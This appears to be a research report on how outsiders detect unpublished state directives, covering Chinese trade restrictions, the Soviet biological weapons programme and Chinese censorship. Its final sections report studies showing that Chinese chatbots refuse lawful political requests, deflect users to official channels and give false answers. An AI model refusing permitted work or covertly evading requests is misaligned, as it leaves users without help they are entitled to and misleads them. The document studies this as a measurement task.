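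1 − (400 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,600 ÷ 2,000) = 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5

Comparing the declines in tonnes would give a different answer. Sales to A fell by 600 tonnes and sales to B by 400, a difference of only 200, because B is the larger customer. Comparing proportions usually makes more sense when the flows differ in size.

The estimate assumes that sales to A would have changed in the same proportion as sales to B if there had been no order. Nobody can test this directly, but an analyst can check whether the two flows moved together in earlier years and repeat the calculation for dates when nobody suspected an order. If gaps of 50% turn up every year or so, another one is weak evidence of an order.

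Several ordinary events could produce exactly the figures in the table:

- **Stockpiling.** Suppose A's factories use 700 tonnes a month throughout. Their owners expect trouble, so they buy 1,000 tonnes a month and store 300. Three months later they start using up the stock and buy only 400.
- **An existing quota.** The exporting country may have announced an annual limit months earlier. If the exporters that serve A have used up most of their allowance and those that serve B have not, sales to A fall much further.
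- **Prices.** A general price rise may cause A's manufacturers to switch to another material, while B's manufacturers have no substitute and keep buying.

Price changes can also hide an order. If sales to A fall from 1,000 tonnes to 400 while the price rises to two and a half times its earlier level, the value of the trade stays the same, and an analyst who has only values would miss the drop in sales.

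The order may also affect the trade flow used for comparison. *What exactly is the panic in Critical Minerals about?* (Parsons, de Vanssay and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding that recorded Chinese exports of germanium, a metal used in electronics, to the United States fell to zero after China restricted them, while its exports to Belgium in 2024 were about 224% higher than in 2022. The increase nearly matched the American loss, which suggests that the metal was reaching the United States through Belgium. Anyone who used Belgium as the untargeted customer would overestimate the damage to American supply.

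### Customs data on the 2010 case

Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, checked the reported rare earth embargo against Japanese import records. He looked at imports of six categories of rare earths through the four ports that handled most of them, which gave him 24 figures a month. He reasoned that an embargo ordered and enforced from Beijing should have caused a steep fall in all 24.

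Imports rose in 46% of the series between August and September, but this is weak evidence against an embargo because the halt reportedly began on 21 September and ships need a few days to reach Japan. October is a better test, and imports still rose in 17% of the series. In November they rose in 41%, although the New York Times was reporting that the ban continued. Johnston concluded that if China's leaders had ordered an embargo, "it was a very ragged one".

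The October figure is also roughly what a broad but incomplete restriction would produce. If imports rose in 17% of 24 series, they fell or stayed level in about 20. A spoken instruction that each customs office applied in its own way might well produce such uneven results. So Johnston's test is good evidence against a complete, uniform halt but weaker evidence against an informal directive. His point that there were steeper falls earlier in 2010, with no talk of an embargo, is harder to answer.

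The main rival explanation is China's published export quotas. In July 2010, China announced that it would cut them by 72% for the rest of the year. Wang and colleagues reply that industry observers did not expect exporters to exhaust their quotas until late October at the earliest, and that traders said even producers with quota left had been dissuaded from exporting. The quota cut therefore explains a shortage in November better than a sudden stop in September.

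Fritz and Evenett (2023), in *The Scramble for Critical Raw Materials*, wrote that the best-known example of rare earths as a weapon "can't be found in the finest-grained UN trade data". According to Parsons and colleagues, Fritz and Evenett compared Chinese exports to the G7 countries and Australia from 2010 to 2019 and found that Australia, not Japan, had the largest monthly declines. Global Trade Alert published Fritz and Evenett's report, but its database lists the 2010 episode as an export ban in force from 21 September to 20 November.

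Neither result rules out a short interruption. Finding which country had the worst months of a decade does not show whether ships left for Japan in the last week of September 2010. Wang and colleagues add that a monthly total can miss a stoppage of a week or two, and that broad product categories mix cheap, plentiful metals such as cerium with scarce, valuable ones. Vekasi confirms the limit of broad categories, since the Japanese codes do not identify dysprosium, for example, which helps the magnets in hybrid car motors withstand heat.

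Vekasi also compared Japan with an untargeted country, the United States, by measuring how widely each spread its rare earth purchases among suppliers, on a scale from 0 (one supplier) to 1 (many). Both countries stood at about 0.2 from 2005 to 2009. Japan then moved towards 0.6, while the United States, which faced the same Chinese quotas, rose for a time and fell back to about 0.4. She concludes that quotas and prices do not fully account for Japan's search for new suppliers. This is evidence that the crisis changed Japanese behaviour, but it does not show that there was an embargo, because Japanese buyers would have looked for other suppliers even if they had only believed in one.

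Chinese customs officers probably held up some shipments to Japan in late September, but it is unlikely that trade stopped completely for two months. It is uncertain who gave the instruction. Johnston heard suggestions that customs officials had slowed approvals on their own initiative, which he thought uncharacteristic of a Chinese bureaucracy. He thought the leadership might have decided to warn Japan, since the stoppage reportedly began when Wen made his toughest demands. Japanese officials later told researchers that they had understood at the time that the central government had issued an order, but their accounts are not a record of the order itself.

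### Australian coal, 2020

In 2020, during a wider dispute between Australia and China, traders reported that Chinese officials had verbally told power companies and steelmakers to stop importing Australian coal. China published no ban. Recorded imports fell, and commercial tracking data showed ships loaded with Australian coal waiting off Chinese ports.

The waiting ships are a type of evidence that the rare-earth case lacked. Buyers don't usually pay to ship a product across the ocean if they no longer want it, so weak demand or full warehouses can't easily explain a queue of loaded ships. Observers can also see a queue sooner than a change in monthly statistics.

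A congested port or an exhausted import quota could also cause a queue. The best check would be to compare Australian coal with coal from other countries arriving at the same ports in the same weeks. If Indonesian or Russian cargoes unloaded while Australian ones waited, congestion would be a poor explanation. The tracking data would still show only where the ships were, and the evidence of what officials had said, and to whom, would still come from traders' reports.

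### Lithuania from 2021

In 2021, Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in Vilnius, and Beijing objected to the name. Lithuanian companies then found that their country had disappeared from China's customs system, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU suspends WTO dispute with China over alleged economic coercion of Lithuania*. Beijing denied imposing restrictions and, as in 2010, attributed the loss of trade to companies' hurt patriotic feelings, which might explain cancelled orders but not a country's disappearance from an official database.

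The trade figures were also far clearer than in 2010. USTR's *China* (2024), the United States' third-party submission in the EU's WTO case, reports that the value of China's imports from Lithuania fell 99.85% in December 2021. Imports from the EU as a whole showed no such trend. The European Commission's *WT/DS610* reports that Lithuania's exports to China fell 80% in the first ten months of 2022 compared with the year before. The two figures are compatible, since some trade could have resumed after a near-total stop.

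China answered that pandemics, exchange rates, logistics and shifts in demand can all affect trade. The United States replied that China had not tried to show which of these had affected Lithuania, or why they had not affected its neighbours. This reply relies on the comparison with untargeted flows, and in this case the gap was too large for stockpiling or price changes to plausibly explain.

The EU's diplomatic service also described evidence that China was pressing companies in other member states to remove Lithuanian inputs from their products (EEAS's *EU refers China to WTO following its trade restrictions on Lithuania*). Trade figures between China and Lithuania would not capture the effects of this pressure. If a German manufacturer dropped a Lithuanian component, Lithuania would lose a sale to Germany, and Germany's exports to China might not change. If China blocked the German product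 instead, exports from the rest of the EU would fall as well, and comparing them with Lithuania's exports would understate the effect of the restrictions.

From February 2022, China formally banned Lithuanian alcohol, beef, dairy products, logs and peat, citing plant and animal health. The EU had to show that these bans and the earlier customs refusals belonged to one unwritten policy, and China argued that the EU could not show this. The United States suggested looking at Chinese domestic law, under which it said policy decisions can be binding even when officials communicate them orally.

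The WTO panel never ruled. It suspended its work in January 2024 at the EU's request, for what an EU spokesman called "technical reasons". A panel's authority lapses after 12 months of suspension, so the EU restarted the case just before the deadline in January 2025 and had it suspended again three days later. The Commission said it wanted to keep monitoring trade, but *EU once again asks to suspend WTO case over China's trade* (2025), from the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, reported that the Commission's lawyers were finding it hard to prove that China had imposed restrictions.

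The EU ended the case in December 2025, explaining in its notice that its key objectives "have been met and relevant trade has resumed" (quoted in Kanth, 2025, *WTO*). Lithuania's foreign ministry did not oppose the withdrawal but said that China still restricted five categories of Lithuanian exports (Via Baltica, *Lithuania*).

Both explanations for the EU's retreat may be true. The customs statistics showed that trade with Lithuania had collapsed and in which month, but not which official gave the instruction, whether it covered all goods, or what Lithuania had to do to have it lifted. By the time trade recovered, the EU also had less reason to keep looking for that evidence.

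### A published ban and an unannounced halt, 2026

Japan faced both open and undeclared restrictions in January 2026. On 6 January, China's commerce ministry announced a ban on exporting dual-use equipment (equipment with both civilian and military uses) to Japan. Two days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that China had also halted rare earths and rare-earth magnets to some Japanese firms, according to FDD's *China Reportedly Blocks Rare Earth Exports to Japan, Targeting Defense Supply Chains* (2026). RSIS (2026) contrasts the security language of the 2026 measures with the "deniable administrative choke point" of 2010. The published ban makes an unpublished one harder to detect, because customs officers could hold back a civilian shipment by treating it as dual-use. Monthly trade figures would look the same whether the officers had misread the rule or followed a private instruction.

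## The Soviet biological weapons programme

Outsiders had much less to count in the Soviet biological weapons programme than in the Chinese trade cases, where they could at least count cargoes. The Soviet state broke a treaty for most of two decades through secret orders to institutes that officially made medicines. This makes the programme the closest precedent for an AI pledge that a government undermines through its own laboratories.

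### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. The Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom were its depositaries, the states that formally look after the treaty, but no organisation was responsible for inspecting members. A state that suspected another of a violation could ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

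The treaty also allows defensive research. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether its work is legal can depend on how much it grows and why.

The United States announced the end of its offensive programme in 1969, but Soviet officials appear not to have believed it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, recounts that the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, during their conversion to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work continued. Zilinskas thinks the Soviet programme's main military backer probably argued that the United States had moved the work to private companies and universities. This belief was mistaken. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review published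 by the Federation of American Scientists, mentions a US disinformation campaign that may have strengthened it.

### Biopreparat

*Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) reports that in 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a classified joint decree launching a new weapons programme. The Soviet Union then signed the treaty, and in 1973 a second joint decree created an organisation called Biopreparat to carry out much of the programme's work.

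Biopreparat officially belonged to a civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defence paid for it and its head held the rank of lieutenant general, as FAS notes. Many of its plants also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad, so the civilian cover story was partly true. Smithson puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, of whom roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat.

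The decrees were written, binding and addressed to state bodies, so they were not informal directives in the strict sense. But like informal directives, they were not based on any published law. Officials also followed them partly out of custom. According to Zilinskas, once the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had made his support for an edict known, officials understood that "there is an opinion" and carried it out without questioning it.

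Very few people knew the whole programme. Smithson describes four levels of access. New recruits believed they were studying how microbes cause disease. At the second level, scientists learned that the work concerned weapons, but their superiors told them it was only for defence against an American programme. At the third level they learned that it was offensive, and at the fourth they received details of particular weapons. A second-level scientist could therefore have sincerely assured a foreign colleague that the Soviet Union was keeping the treaty. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions.

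### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the first public report to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt that October. American analysts then re-examined satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

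The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) attributed the outbreak to an accident at the facility and found a "high probability" of an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but found too little evidence of current production.

The Soviet government said that people had eaten meat from infected animals. Soviet physicians who visited the United States in 1988 reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 on the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had earlier asked to examine its evidence, called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with existing knowledge of anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

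His view was reasonable, because anthrax had long been present in the region's livestock and much of the American intelligence was second-hand. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing extraordinary. American intelligence agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and investigators, including Meselson, had found the charge unsubstantiated.

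The timing also seemed wrong for a single leak. Specialists thought that inhaled anthrax made people ill within two to six days, yet new cases had appeared for about six weeks. American analysts explained the later deaths by supposing that some victims had eaten contaminated meat after the leak. That explanation was probably wrong, although the analysts were right that a leak had caused the outbreak.

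### Matching the victims to the wind

Meselson finally got permission to investigate on site in June 1992, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) draws instead on a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, notes that pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies, names from gravestones, and interviews with survivors and relatives. From these sources the team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

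The investigators knew the home and workplace of 66 patients (not the same group as the 66 dead) and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of the patients fell within a strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it, and counting them at home brought the total to 60. This slightly favours the theory of a release from Compound 19, but the pattern is clear without it.

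Five patients who were military reservists helped establish the date of exposure. They lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes at an army base inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those two events, weather reports from the local airport show wind blowing along the strip only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. Fewer than 2% of reports for the rest of the month show wind from that direction.

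Animals had also died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 km away. Contaminated meat could hardly have caused cases in people and sheep along a line that matched the wind on a single day. The late cases could be explained by experiments on monkeys, which had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the longest incubation in a fatal case was 43 days. Meselson called the results "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

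The amount released is much less certain. Meselson and colleagues worked backwards from a pipe workshop 2.8 km downwind, where about 2% of the workers died:

1. They assumed that 8,000 inhaled spores would kill half of those exposed, and that people vary in susceptibility as much as monkeys do. On those assumptions, nine spores would kill 2%.
2. Their model of the drifting cloud implies that a worker in the shop inhaled roughly 2.25 of every billion spores released.
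3. Dividing nine by 2.25 billionths gives 4 billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams.

Other assumptions about susceptibility give a figure 150 times larger, or nearly a gram. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kg. The difference mattered because a gram might escape from permitted vaccine research, while kilograms would point to weapons production. Experts on the American side ridiculed the low estimate. But the size of a leak is a poor guide to how much a plant holds, and Meselson and colleagues said that the compound's activities were still unknown. Former participants in the Soviet programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent at an anthrax production plant.

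Russian defence officials kept denying it. In a 1998 interview, a general responsible for biological defence said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's own compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19.

### Ambiguous photographs

Another site, Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea, was the programme's open-air test range, as American analysts had suspected since 1951. High-altitude photographs taken in 1957 showed more than 150 buildings, a walled compound that might be a laboratory, and five possible test sites, each with a tower. Lexow and Hoptman's *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, an article for the CIA's internal readers, explains why the analysts still could not confirm their suspicion and came to doubt it. The grids for measuring how germs spread looked too small, the island had no proper airstrip, and there were buildings on a smaller island downwind. The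 analysts also reasoned that an advanced Soviet programme should have come to light by then.

Satellite images were also ambiguous after the treaty. Smithson points out that biological weapons facilities have few distinctive external features and that their equipment is also used to make medicines and dairy products. The images of Sverdlovsk were more suggestive, but the trucks and roadblocks they showed would fit a natural outbreak too. Meselson and colleagues found that fire brigades had washed buildings in the worst-hit district and that uninspected meat had been burned at highway checkpoints. The images became useful only after émigrés had told analysts where and when to look.

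### The defectors and the first visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. He could explain what the buildings were for. Microbiologist David Kelly, who took part in all the British and American visits that followed, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Western governments already had an impressive catalogue of intelligence, but that it took Pasechnik to persuade senior policymakers.

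Internal papers published in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show how Soviet officials kept up the deception. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. The defence minister objected that sharing information would contradict earlier denials, and the next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the "unfortunate ambiguous wording". After the British and American ambassadors protested in May, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading history of the programme. It is unclear how much Gorbachev already knew. Hoffman considers his earlier role uncertain, but Smithson reports that he approved a five-year weapons plan in 1987.

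British and American experts visited four institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the terms had given Soviet officials time to clean up. At one site, officials cited quarantine to keep the visitors out of plague laboratories. At another, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials said milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors recognised many of these explanations as false because Pasechnik had described the sites in detail.

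Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, had accompanied the visits on the Soviet side before he moved to the United States and confirmed the deception. In *Biohazard*, he describes himself as Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, a position that gave him a wider view than Pasechnik had. But Zilinskas noted in an earlier article that the insiders' accounts cover only the supposedly civilian side of the programme. The larger military side stayed secret.

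Russian President Boris Yeltsin told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct, and said so publicly that spring. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet, the first reason he gave was that nobody had asked him about it.

| Event | Date | Time since the treaty opened for signature |
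|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk outbreak begins | April 1979 | 7 years |
| US assessment finds a "high probability" of a programme | March 1980 | almost 8 years |
| Pasechnik defects | October 1989 | 17½ years |
| First visits to Biopreparat | January 1991 | almost 19 years |
| Yeltsin's admission to Bush | February 1992 | almost 20 years |
| Meselson and colleagues publish their reconstruction | November 1994 | over 22 years |

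Almost ten of those years passed between the American assessment and the departure of Pasechnik, the first high-level defector. Russia admitted to the programme 28 months later, though the collapse of the Soviet Union helped bring this about.

### The trilateral process

In September 1992 the US, UK and Russian governments issued a joint statement in which Russia said that it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. Kelly reports that Russia also agreed to let the other two countries visit any non-military biological site. The two countries visited four sites in all, in October 1993 and January 1994, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament.

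The visitors never got into the military sites. At the civilian ones, Russia defined a site by its legal boundaries, so they could not explore suspicious buildings next door that belonged to another organisation. They found hardened production halls and aerosol test chambers, but no "smoking gun". The public learned little because the agreement made the exchanges confidential, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1994). The process petered out in 1996.

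Russia had also insisted on return visits. When its team asked to see two sites belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, the company agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to Washington's rejection of a draft verification protocol for the treaty in July 2001. Rissanen (2002) recounts in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* that in December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate. The treaty still has no inspectors. Dando and Whitby (2025) argue that strengthening it will probably require declarations, visits and inspections, like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

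### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI has the same dual-use problem. Just as a fermenter can make medicine or anthrax, a data centre can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, and satellite images would show little difference. An AI treaty that allowed defensive research would also share the biological treaty's difficulty in judging purpose, because a laboratory that builds a hacking model to test its own country's defences does much the same work as one that builds it for an attack.

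A government also would not have to invent a civilian cover, since an AI company already has real products and customers. Secrecy might also be easier to maintain in some cases, because a request to give an intelligence agency an untested model might involve only a handful of people, while Biopreparat needed dozens of sites and tens of thousands of employees.

The Soviet state owned Biopreparat and controlled its scientists' careers, while a privately owned AI company has investors and lawyers who may resist a government request or reveal it. But a company also has trade secrets to protect, and the Pfizer visits suggest that it may fight even an inspection its own government has accepted. Such resistance would be a problem for any treaty that relies on challenge inspections.

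Outsiders could never test Biopreparat's weapons, but they can test any AI model that a company releases.

The biggest difference between the Soviet programme and AI development is probably the staff. Many Soviet weapons scientists lived in closed cities that were left off maps, only a few could travel abroad, and those who objected had no whistleblower protection and felt unable to quit. AI researchers often change employers and take what they know with them. It is hard to imagine them all staying silent for 17 years, unless a government moved the sensitive work to a small group with security clearances.

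## China: instructions to media, platforms and chatbots

Chinese censorship instructions have leaked far more often than the secret that Soviet weapons scientists mostly kept until 1989. This is because officials must keep telling editors and internet companies what to publish or remove, and some recipients pass the instructions on. Outsiders have also learned about Chinese policy by reading official newspapers closely and by testing websites and chatbots.

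### How officials instruct editors and platforms

The Communist Party's control is most direct at its own newspaper, the People's Daily. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) draws on an account by Guoguang Wu, a commentary editor there from 1985 to 1989. According to Wu, party leaders assigned subjects and set limits on how the paper could treat them. Editors sent drafts to leaders for revision, and the party's general secretary had to approve the most important editorials. Disobedience could end an editor's career. After Deng Tuo, the editor-in-chief, chose not to promote some of Mao Zedong's speeches in 1957, Mao called him "a dead man running the paper" and removed him.

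The Chinese state leaves most online censorship to private companies. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* counts a deletion as censorship only if the government asked for it, formally or informally, and the company faced real consequences for refusing. Under this definition, a platform that removes advertisements for a rival is just moderating content. Someone who sees a post disappear usually can't tell whether it was censored or moderated.

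Some officials work inside the companies. A former censor at the social media site Weibo told Radio Free Asia that he acted on daily instructions to delete "sensitive" content, and that a unit of the internet police worked in the company's censorship centre in Tianjin.

Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, argues that so much criticism of the government, and even attempts to organise opposition, survive on Chinese platforms mainly because the government depends on companies whose incentives differ from its own. Other scholars had attributed this to deliberate tolerance or a lack of capacity. If Miller is right, a critical post that stays online is weak evidence that officials never asked for its removal.

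### Leaked directives

China Digital Times, a website that follows Chinese internet controls, collects and translates leaked instructions, which Chinese journalists and bloggers call "Directives from the Ministry of Truth". Its editors check the instructions against official Chinese media to confirm that they were carried out. They warn that officials sometimes give directives orally, so the published wording may not be exact, and that the date given may be the day of the leak.

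This check can't confirm a directive that the media ignored, so the collection probably makes officials look more effective than they are. The check also wouldn't catch a forger who watched how newspapers covered a story and then wrote an instruction to fit. A match with a document that leaked separately is a better test, and two large leaks have made such matches possible.

The first came from a former employee of Weibo's censorship department, who gave several hundred pages of logs to the Committee to Protect Journalists. The employee told CPJ that the logs cover most of the department's internal orders between April 2011 and late 2014 (*The business of censorship*, 2016). At least one entry matches a directive that China Digital Times published with the same date.

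The second leak came from the Hangzhou office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A hacker group gave the New York Times and ProPublica more than 3,200 directives and 1,800 other files from the office, many of them about the coronavirus. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers leak documents revealing China's coronavirus censorship* reports that the two news organisations verified many of the documents, and that China Digital Times had obtained some of them independently. The simplest explanation for the overlap is that the documents are real, unless both copies came from the same forger.

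A genuine document may not be a government instruction. In June 2025, RNZ (2025) carried a report by Australia's ABC on more than 230 pages of censorship instructions supplied by industry insiders. Social media platforms had written them for multi-channel networks, the companies that manage online video creators. They are good evidence of what the platforms wanted removed, but a reader has to infer how much of it the regulator had asked for. The Weibo logs have the same limitation because they record a company's internal orders.

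### Reading propaganda for intentions

Outsiders without leaked documents can study what a government says in public. During the Second World War, the US Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service monitored German radio to infer what Nazi leaders expected and planned. Alexander George, one of its analysts, later compared these inferences with captured German documents, including the diaries of propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. In a study published in 1959, he judged 81% of the inferences accurate, according to *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal CIA memo on the history of propaganda analysis.

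The analysts used their knowledge of past broadcasts to work out what a new one was meant to achieve, then asked which expectation, plan or event would give German leaders that goal. British analysts, for example, assumed that Goebbels would not promise the public retaliation against Britain too long before he could deliver it, and used this to estimate when Germany expected its V-weapons to be ready.

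The 81% figure is impressive, but it covers only the inferences that George could score against the German record, and he was assessing the work of his own former service. The figure also depends on how hard the questions were, since an analyst who mostly makes easy inferences, such as that a losing army is worried, will usually be right.

George also recorded failures. According to the CIA's review of his book, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, nobody had told the American analysts to look for German concern about an Allied landing in North Africa, and they kept looking for signs that Germany expected one across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

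Analysts later applied similar methods to China, where the past use of a phrase often mattered more than its wording. In 1971, China's foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft, and analysts could safely ignore it because nothing had followed the previous 495. In December 1978, however, analysts checked the files and found that Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threats Beijing had not used since it invaded India in 1962. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later.

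### The Policy Change Index

Chan and Zhong automated part of this reading. Their Policy Change Index measures how far the People's Daily has departed from its recent habits in choosing front-page articles. They used about 1.9 million articles published between May 1946 and March 2019, 11.8% of which appeared on the front page. For each quarter, they proceed as follows:

1. They take the articles from the previous five years and use 80% of them to train and tune a neural network. It learns to judge from an article's text, and from details such as its length, whether it ran on the front page.
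2. They test the network on the other 20%, and then on the articles from the new quarter.
3. The index is the difference between the two test scores, ignoring the sign.

The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the network's front-page picks that really ran there) with recall (the share of real front-page articles that it picked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

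Suppose that a test set has 100 front-page articles. The network labels 100 articles as front-page and gets 80 right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. The new quarter also has 100 front-page articles, and the network again labels 100 but gets only 60 right, so F1 falls to 0.6. The index is the difference between the two F1 scores, 0.2. A jump like this would suggest that editors had new priorities.

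A sudden improvement in the network's score also counts as a sign of policy change. Before 1993, reformers and conservatives in the party disagreed about markets, so a pro-market article might reach the front page one day and not the next, and the network scored poorly. Its score rose sharply in early 1993 because the front page had begun to favour reform consistently.

| Policy change | Date in Chan and Zhong's chronology | What the index did |
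|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | May 1958 | Rose months earlier |
| Cultural Revolution | May 1966 | Gave no advance warning |
| Start of economic reform | December 1978 | Rose months earlier |
| Tiananmen crackdown and pause in reform | June 1989 | Missed it |
| Faster reform under Jiang Zemin | November 1993 | Rose in the first quarter of 1993 |
| Slower reform under Hu Jintao | October 2005 | Rose in the first quarter of 2004 |
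| Four trillion yuan stimulus | November 2008 | Gave no advance warning |
| Xi Jinping's ideological and economic initiatives | April and November 2013 | Rose in the first quarter of 2013 |

The lead time depends heavily on the date chosen for the policy change. The rise in early 2004 came about 18 months before the date in the table, but only about six months before Hu first used the new policy's slogan. In 1993 the index arguably moved late. Deng Xiaoping had toured southern China to promote reform in early 1992, and the party had endorsed the "Socialist Market Economy" that October, months before the index moved.

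Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms up to 2019, and they got similar results with two-year and ten-year training windows. But they tested the index on a handful of events that historians had already identified. They also used a numerical representation of Chinese words built from People's Daily articles up to 2017, so, as they acknowledge, even the network for the 1950s used some information from later decades. Forecasts published before the events would be a stronger test.

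The index shows when priorities have changed but not what the new ones are. To find that out, Chan and Zhong sampled articles that the network had misclassified and sorted them by topic. For early 1993, these articles suggested that the new priorities were reforming state-owned companies and supporting private ones.

The index can detect only what leaders are willing to publicise, which is its most serious limit for studying informal directives. On 4 June 1989, the day of the Tiananmen crackdown, the People's Daily ran only one article about it, barely a hundred words long. A government that wants millions of officials to change course has to tell them, and its main newspaper is a good way to do that, but it can ask five AI companies for something privately.

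### Testing what platforms delete

Researchers can also observe censorship by checking which posts disappear. For the Citizen Lab report *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity*, Ng (2015) downloaded more than 36,000 public posts from the blogging section of the Chinese app WeChat to identify what kinds of content the platform removed.

Deletions alone are inconclusive, because censored posts may differ from surviving ones in ways that researchers overlook. King, Pan and Roberts therefore ran the experiment described in *A randomized experimental study of censorship in China*, and concluded that local social media sites had much more freedom than scholars had thought in how they censored, but not in what. Different methods at two sites are therefore poor evidence that the sites received different orders.

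King, Pan and Roberts also found that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online while suppressing posts that could help people act together. Later researchers could therefore check chatbots for this pattern, which is more specific than a general reluctance to discuss politics.

### China's published rules for chatbots

Chinese chatbot developers work under public rules, summarised in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, among other things. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people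 must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. Article 21 refers to several other laws for penalties. The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024.

The regulator also publicly reports some of its enforcement. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology", and afterwards reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The conversations that led to these changes stayed private. Because the categories in Article 4 are broad, regulators and companies have a lot to discuss.

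### What chatbots refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, repeating each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between zero and 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers, and one described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. However, most of the models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek's and GPT-4o are from 2025.

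Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise test on newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, in matched versions about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. The versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows the share of English-language requests that the models explicitly refused.

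| Models | About China | About a foreign country | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from American developers | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. The rest of the request stayed the same, so general caution about politics can't explain the difference. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and suggested official channels.

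The Chinese models also refused more requests to help organise people (59.7%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6%). They refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government. This fits the earlier findings about deleted posts, where the potential for collective action mattered more than criticism.

A simpler comparison in the same study gave a weaker result. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American models on political requests and on other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.243) and disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

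### Answers that replace refusals

Counting only open refusals can be misleading, because models can also avoid a request without declining it, for example by referring the user to official channels. In Liu and colleagues' study, Chinese models did this in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

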